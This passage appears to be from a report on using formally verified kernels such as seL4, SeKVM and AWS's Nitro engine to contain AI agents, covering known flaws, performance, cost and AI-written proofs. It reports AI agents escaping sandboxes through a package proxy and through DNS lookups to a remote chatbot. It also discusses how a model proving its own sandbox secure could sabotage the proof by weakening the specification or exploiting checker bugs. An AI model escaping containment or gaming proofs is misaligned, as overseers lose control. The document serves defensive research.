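The July 2026 flaw in seL4 on x86 was a true virtual machine escape. Each virtual machine in seL4 has its own monitor, which runs as an ordinary program. Heiser leaves the monitor out of the trusted computing base because the kernel should contain it. The flaw, which was present in releases for two years, let a malicious monitor and guest together run their own code inside the kernel. A guest could not have used it alone, so an agent inside one would first have had to take over the monitor.

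An engineer at Neutrality found the November 2025 x86 flaw, which had been in every release from 4.0.0 to 13.0.0. Companies that want to run virtual machines on x86 have to use a configuration that has no proof, and the flaw in it was the kind a proof would have caught.

The cache flaw is more troubling, because it affected configurations that the Foundation lists as verified. It was in every earlier version, so it must date from at least July 2014, when the code became public. It went unnoticed for 12 years even though the Foundation runs hundreds of tests for every code change and heavily tests the hardware functions that the proofs assume are correct. A program needed certain capabilities to trigger the flaw, and two common toolkits for building systems on seL4 don't give their components those capabilities. The flaw could only cause a crash.

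The two flaws that affected verified configurations were both in operations that the proof assumes to be correct, so neither was an error in the proof. Of the flaws in the table, only the x86 escape gave control of the kernel, and no security theorem covered the x86 configuration.

### The record of the proved code

The Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of ordinary code, so seL4's 10,000 verified lines would normally contain 10 to 30. If bugs occurred at random at the lower rate, the chance of the code having none would be about 1 in 22,000. Even if people could find only a third of such bugs, the chance of finding none would be about 4%.

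Comparing verified and unverified code within seL4 gives better evidence. The same developers wrote the verified and unverified configurations to similar standards and tested them in similar ways. Defects have turned up in the unverified code for multicore support and x86 virtualization. Within verified configurations, the seL4 Foundation has found small defects in every category of code that the proof assumes to be correct, but none in the code the proof covers. This pattern is hard to explain by anything other than the proof.

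CompCert, a verified C compiler, has a similar record. Researchers generated random programs to check whether compilers produced wrong code. According to the Foundation, they used about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no such errors in the version under development in early 2011, but they found some in every other compiler they tested.

In 2021, the US defense research agency DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to take over a drone that used seL4, and nobody succeeded. This is weak evidence by itself, because the attackers were human and had only a few days.

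AI models have now searched seL4 as well. In 2026, after the July release, the Foundation released version 17.0.0 and thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems it fixed. All the problems that the Foundation describes were in unverified configurations or in code that the proofs leave out. By contrast, OpenAI's search of Linux, which is unverified, found exploitable flaws throughout the kernel. It would be useful to know how much effort Anthropic spent on seL4's proved code. If its models searched that code as thoroughly as the rest, the absence of reported problems there would strongly support the proof.

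### The claim that a verified kernel is escape-proof

Some descriptions of verified systems suggest that an attacker cannot escape. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 whitepaper* calls the kernel "bug free" in a very strong sense, but only "with respect to its specification", a condition a hurried reader could easily miss. InfoQ describes the Nitro engine as providing mathematically proven isolation.

The record does not show that a verified kernel is enough to contain an agent. One flaw let a guest and its monitor take over an seL4 kernel built without a proof, and another could crash an seL4 kernel that had a proof. A verified kernel would also not have prevented most of the known incidents, in which agents left through a package proxy or an open internet connection. A system built on seL4 would still need network code. If it used the Linux code that contained PwnEscape, that code would run outside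 the kernel, so an attacker who exploited it would gain control of a network program instead of the whole host. That is a large improvement, but a program with access to the network card may be all an agent needs.

People who work on verification mostly agree that it has limits. June Andronick, who helped verify seL4 and now runs Proofcraft, told users in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that verified does not mean zero bugs, because proofs have assumptions and a limited scope. The seL4 Foundation says in its vulnerability reporting policy that only some configurations have proofs and that it wants to hear about flaws in the others.

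Their main reply to critics is that a proof reduces what people have to check. An auditor of a verified seL4 configuration can concentrate on a short list of assumptions and about 1,500 lines of assembler and startup code, whereas an auditor of Linux faces millions of lines. AI search strengthens this argument. OpenAI's search of Linux cost about three cents per line, and at that rate one pass over those 1,500 lines would cost less than $50. Even at a hundred times that price, a laboratory could afford to repeat the search with every new model.

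The argument works less well for hardware and firmware, which contain far more than 1,500 lines. Their source is often secret, and replacing a flawed processor takes much longer than installing a patch. Critics such as Coopersmith are therefore right that attackers will move to whatever a proof leaves out. But attackers would have to find a flaw there, whereas on an ordinary Linux host they can use flaws in the hardware, the firmware and also any kernel code that a guest can reach.

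Andronick also warned that developers use "verified" for very different results. A proof may show only that a system never divides by zero, or it may cover all of the system's behavior. It may describe a simplified model of the program or the machine code that actually runs. A laboratory comparing two verified products should therefore read the theorems and check that they apply to the processor, the number of cores and the devices it plans to use.

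## Running AI workloads on a verified boundary

Agents need ordinary Linux programs and a network, and some need GPUs. Verified kernels support some of these better than others. After the Trail of Bits test, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that containing an agent with an ordinary virtual machine "won't work". A laboratory could replace the most exposed part of the host's code with a small verified core, but it would then have to decide where everything else should run.

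### Guests, drivers and a small core

In this design, the core runs directly on the hardware and controls each compartment's access to memory, devices and processor time. Each agent gets a virtual machine running ordinary Linux, so its tools work as usual. Each virtual machine has its own monitor, and each device driver runs in its own compartment.

LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, shows how the drivers can work. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025) describes how a program sends a packet. The program writes the packet into its own memory area and puts a reference to it in a queue. A component called the virtualiser collects references from all the programs and sets the order in which their packets are sent. The driver then passes the references to the network card. The driver cannot read the packets because the core gives it no access to the programs'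 memory areas.

Components this simple can be very small. On one board, the LionsOS network driver has 397 lines, compared with 10,678 for the Linux driver, and the virtualisers for sending and receiving total 282 lines. The much larger TCP/IP code runs inside each program that uses the network, so exploiting it gives an attacker control only of a program it already controls. LionsOS can also run a Linux driver in a small virtual machine, which avoids writing a new one. A storage driver run this way needs about 12 MiB of memory.

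| Where the agent finds a flaw | Ordinary KVM host | Verified core with separate drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Guest kernel | Control of its own virtual machine | The same |
| Virtual machine monitor | A process on the host, from which it can attack the host kernel | Its own monitor, which has no rights over other guests |
| Host network code, as in PwnEscape | Control of the host | Control of the compartment that holds the network code |
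| KVM, as in Januscape | Control of the host | No such flaw, if the proof covers the configuration |
| Software that creates guests and sets their permissions | Control of every guest | Control of every guest |

Flaws in the guest's Linux, including the 948 that OpenAI exploited, would no longer be enough for an agent to reach other guests. It would also need a flaw in something the laboratory still trusts, such as the virtualiser, the firmware, the management software or the IOMMU. Without a correctly configured IOMMU, an agent that took over a driver could make the network card overwrite memory anywhere, so keeping the driver in a separate compartment would give no protection.

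The network services also remain trusted, as the package proxy was at OpenAI. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) mentions a newer case, in which OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model in September 2026 after an agent used DNS, the service that looks up internet addresses, to reach a remote chatbot. A verified kernel would not have prevented this, because it would still have delivered the lookups correctly.

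Operators can also apply formal methods to the permissions themselves. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) describes translating the policy of OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, into logical formulas. A program called a solver then searches for a permitted action that breaks a rule. This could reveal that two harmless-looking permissions together open a path to the internet. This check would not have found the flaws in Artifactory, because the policy specifies only what the proxy should do, and the flaws were in its code.

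### Speed

Microkernels have a reputation for being slow, because each packet or file request passes through several compartments and the processor has to switch between them. Heiser and colleagues tested this by sending packets to a program that returned each one immediately.

| Test | Linux | LionsOS |
|---|---|---|
| Arm board, 1 Gb/s, one core | About 500 Mb/s, with the core fully busy | 1 Gb/s, with a third of the core to spare |
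| Arm board, 1 Gb/s, four cores | Less than 1 Gb/s | 1 Gb/s |
| x86 machine, 10 Gb/s, one core | About 4 Gb/s, with the core fully busy | 10 Gb/s, with a fifth of the core to spare |

Switching between compartments had little effect. When the team adjusted its measurements to simulate free switching, LionsOS gained almost nothing.

These results probably overstate how well an AI sandbox would perform. The test program ran directly on LionsOS, while an agent's programs would run inside a Linux guest, which adds virtualization overhead. LionsOS is also designed for embedded systems such as cars and drones, where the designer knows the workload in advance and can leave out everything the workload doesn't need. Heiser and colleagues say they do not yet aim to support cloud servers.

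SeKVM provides better evidence for Linux guests because Li and colleagues kept most of KVM. The SeKVM team reports modest overhead on real applications. On Arm servers running many multiprocessor virtual machines at once, a later version performed about as well as ordinary KVM. But a summary of the work, also titled *A secure and formally verified Linux KVM hypervisor*, notes that the threat model assumes virtual machines do not deliberately reveal their own data, though an agent running inside one might.

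The published speeds for AWS's verified Nitro Isolation Engine don't show how much the engine slows workloads, if at all. InfoQ reports that the database ClickHouse ran 36% faster on Graviton5 than on the previous generation, but that figure compares two processors rather than Graviton5 with and without the engine.

### Cores, schedules and GPUs

| | seL4 | SeKVM | Nitro Isolation Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
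| Processors with proved isolation between virtual machines | 64-bit Arm | Arm | Graviton5, an Arm processor |
| Several cores | Proof in progress, with a separate kernel on each core | Proved | In use on 192-core processors, but the proof's coverage is unclear |
| Networking | 10 Gb/s measured, on x86 | Through the host's Linux | Through AWS's own hardware |
| Availability | Open source | Research system | Rented servers |

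No version of seL4 yet has both the measured speeds and the strongest proofs. LionsOS uses the kernel's real-time configuration. Proofcraft (2026) finished the functional correctness proof for that configuration in June, but only on RISC-V processors, and still has to adapt it to 64-bit Arm. The 10 Gb/s test ran on x86, where seL4 has no isolation proof.

Scheduling is another obstacle. The confidentiality proof used to require a fixed timetable, built into the kernel, that gave each group of programs a set share of processor time. Since version 15.0.0, an operator can load new timetables while the system runs, for example to give virtual machines more time while they start. Fixed shares still suit agents badly, because an agent's share would go unused while it waits for a model's reply. An operator who mainly fears escapes could put all guests in one group. The integrity proof would still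 apply, but the proof that guests cannot learn one another's secrets would not.

Closing the timing leaks that the proofs don't cover would take more processor time. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains that the kernel would have to divide the shared caches between guests, clear each core's own state when switching guests, and make every switch take a fixed amount of time.

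GPU support is much further behind. LionsOS can use a GPU through a Linux driver in a virtual machine, but only to display images. Training needs the GPU to run programs and exchange data with other GPUs at high speed, and Heiser and colleagues report no test of this.

### Sandboxes for evaluation

The short coding evaluation described earlier could run on a verified boundary now, on AWS's Graviton5 servers. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* reports that the engine's proof covers the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. These are the operations a short-lived sandbox needs most. The Mainstream reports that AWS is marketing the processor for AI agents.

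To benefit from the engine, a laboratory would have to rent a separate virtual machine for each task. If it ran 50 microVMs inside one rented machine, unverified software would separate them, and the engine would protect only AWS and its other customers. The laboratory would also need its own rules for outbound traffic. Tasks that depend on x86 programs would need an emulator, which is slow.

Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. Laboratories should wait for such a review before relying on the engine alone, but they can already use it as one of several layers.

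A laboratory that wants to own its machines would have more work. TII, a research institute in the United Arab Emirates, found that seL4 lacked the virtualization support that many uses outside data centers need, and that adapting it takes engineering time. One practical design would give each machine a fixed number of slots, each with one core and a set amount of memory, and load a fresh Linux guest into a slot for each task. LionsOS already allows placeholders for programs to be chosen later. A version with matching proofs is unlikely before the seL4 Foundation's 2027 target for the real-time configuration.

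### Training clusters

On a GPU machine, seL4's 10,000 verified lines would be less than 0.2% of the trusted code if Linux's 6.35-million-line driver for AMD graphics chips stayed in the trusted computing base. Even if each virtual machine had its own GPU and driver, the GPU's firmware would still be trusted and unverified.

Fast networking with RDMA weakens the guarantee further, because network cards and switches across the cluster can change a machine's memory. A proof about that machine's kernel therefore depends on all of that hardware.

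A laboratory could get more from a verified kernel by running it on the gateway that every message must pass through at the edge of the cluster. If a thousand agents each exchanged 10 kilobytes of text a second with the outside, the gateway would carry 80 Mb/s, well within what LionsOS handled on a cheap Arm board. An agent that exploited a flaw in the program that reads the messages would then control only that program's compartment. LionsOS already runs the web server for the seL4 project's site, a job of similar complexity.

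### What a proof costs

seL4's original proof cost roughly $350 per line of code, according to Heiser and colleagues, or about $3 million in all. CompCert, the verified compiler, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof, as *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) recounts. At seL4's rate, a monitor with 83,000 lines would cost $29 million, and probably far more, since the effort grows faster than the size of the code.

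Models now do much of this work, though at first they needed close direction. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code could complete many difficult steps but still needed a person as its "project manager". F\* is a language for writing programs and proving them correct. Its developers' *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* dates the change to late 2025, when agents became able to write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs.

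Researchers have tested how well AI models can prove theorems about seL4. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that a fairly small model proved 51.67% of 660 important seL4 theorems, compared with 27.06% for earlier work. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) shows why general models had struggled. Two of them identified a theorem about swapping capabilities as part of seL4, but could not correctly use a proof command that the seL4 team relies on, even when given the error messages. A system that combined a model with a search through possible proof steps proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a different seL4 test set.

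In both tests, people had already broken a large proof into theorems small enough to prove separately, which is some of the hardest work. *KVerus* (2026) comes closer to new work on a kernel. Its system wrote proofs for 23 unverified functions in CortenMM, a memory manager written in Rust, and those proofs made up 21% of the project's proof code. The system succeeded on 51% of tasks that involved whole code repositories.

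The largest results are in other kinds of software:

- Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith gives the length of the proofs as 180 million lines. That is nearly 1.5 million per library, more than all of seL4's proofs.
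- Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used agents from Google DeepMind to verify the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the Arm machine code.
- Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof that covers everything a small Linux program does on an x86 processor. The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V, which makes this relevant to the servers most laboratories own.

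All three projects worked on machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. None of them verified a hypervisor, where many cores change the same memory tables at once.

Recent work in mathematics shows how much formal proof AI models can now write. *Formal Proof with LLMs* (Kaliszyk, 2026) reports that models wrote 78,277 lines about topology in 19 working days, using the same proof assistant as the seL4 and Nitro teams. That is about 4,100 lines a day, compared with roughly 80 per person per day for the original seL4 team. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million lines. Mathematicians had agreed for centuries on what Fermat's theorem states, but nobody has an equally settled statement of what a hypervisor should do.

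In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), a coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software, and supervising it cost 20 to 40 times less than verifying code by hand would have. With the same saving, verifying the 83,000-line monitor would cost roughly $0.7 million to $1.5 million instead of $29 million. This estimate is optimistic because Philipp's agent wrote new code with the proofs in mind, and the proofs still missed several critical defects.

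### Getting the specification right

Those escaped defects illustrate the main objection to proofs that are easy to produce, which is that a model can prove almost anything about a program, including properties that don't matter. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficulty moves to choosing the specification and the assumptions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations of ordinary language into formal rules are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning.

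Verified software can also fail because of bugs in code that the proofs don't cover. Symbolic Software (2026) describes a formally verified cryptographic library that produced wrong outputs because of a bug in an unverified layer. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), Claude helped test a program whose proofs had been checked by Lean, a proof assistant. The program itself had no memory errors in 105 million runs, but testing found two bugs outside the proofs.

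Advocates reply that people can review specifications even when they can't read the proofs. The 6.5 million lines about Signal depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including a description of how the processor behaves. At 100 lines an hour, one reviewer could read them in six or seven weeks, though the work is tedious. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* calls writing such a trusted base the main human bottleneck, mostly because Claude's definitions worked but were hard to read.

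Memory isolation is one of the easier things to specify. The rule that no guest's table may contain another guest's page is one line long and would stay the same for years. The network policy is much harder to specify because it must identify which of thousands of legitimate requests an agent could misuse. Reviewers can test a specification by putting an old flaw back into the code and checking that the proof fails.

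Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that only mathematical proof can keep very powerful AI under control. Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a model of the world, and that nobody can model people and physical events precisely enough to guarantee safety. His objection is strong against a claim that an AI will do no harm, but weaker against one about which memory a guest can change, because the processor's manual already defines nearly everything in that claim. The objection still applies to processor leaks and to staff whom an agent persuades to help.

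### Proofs written by the model they would contain

A laboratory might ask a model to prove that the sandbox containing it is secure. A model trying to escape could weaken the specification, assume the result it was supposed to prove, or exploit a bug in the proof checker.

The first two are fairly easy to block. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of how well agents write proofs about Rust code, forbids agents to change the program or its specification, or to use commands that accept a statement without proof, and a separate program checks for cheating. A laboratory can apply the same rules by keeping the approved specification on a machine the model cannot reach.

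Bugs in proof checkers are a real danger. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very good at finding flaws in Lean's checker, and Lean's developers published two accounts of such flaws in August. They responded by adding four independent or partly independent checkers, and a single command now runs them all. Claude, under heavy supervision, wrote one of these, con-leche, and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Lean's original checker, not Claude, verified that proof. A false proof would now have to get past several programs written by different authors in different languages.

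This defense works better for a small boundary than for a huge project. Con-leche checks Lean's main mathematics library, about 2.5 million lines, in around 100 seconds, so a laboratory could recheck a hypervisor's proof before every evaluation. De Moura says the independent checkers do not yet scale to the largest AI-written proofs, some of which exceed 50 million lines. However, the seL4 and Nitro proofs are written in Isabelle/HOL, so Lean's new checkers cannot check them directly.

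### Whether the money is better spent elsewhere

The strongest practical objection is that other defenses would give more protection for less money. Of the seven publicly documented escape routes, a verified kernel would clearly have closed only the Linux flaw of July 19, which already had a fix. A laboratory that still gives its sandboxes a shared package proxy should fix that before paying for proofs.

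But patching cannot remove flaws that nobody has found. seL4's original proof cost about two and a half times as much as OpenAI's October search of Linux. A laboratory has to repeat such a search with every stronger model, while a proof stays valid until someone changes the code or discovers that an assumption is false. Disconnecting a machine from the network costs less than a search or a proof, but its guests still share a kernel, and some evaluations need a network.

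A single laboratory also doesn't have to pay for the whole boundary. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends funding proofs for widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, with a concrete plan for getting the verified versions adopted, and using other measures for larger code. A microVM monitor would qualify, as would a small core beneath KVM. The Linux kernel and the GPU drivers are too large, so for some years a laboratory will have to keep them inside the guest or assume that an agent can break them.
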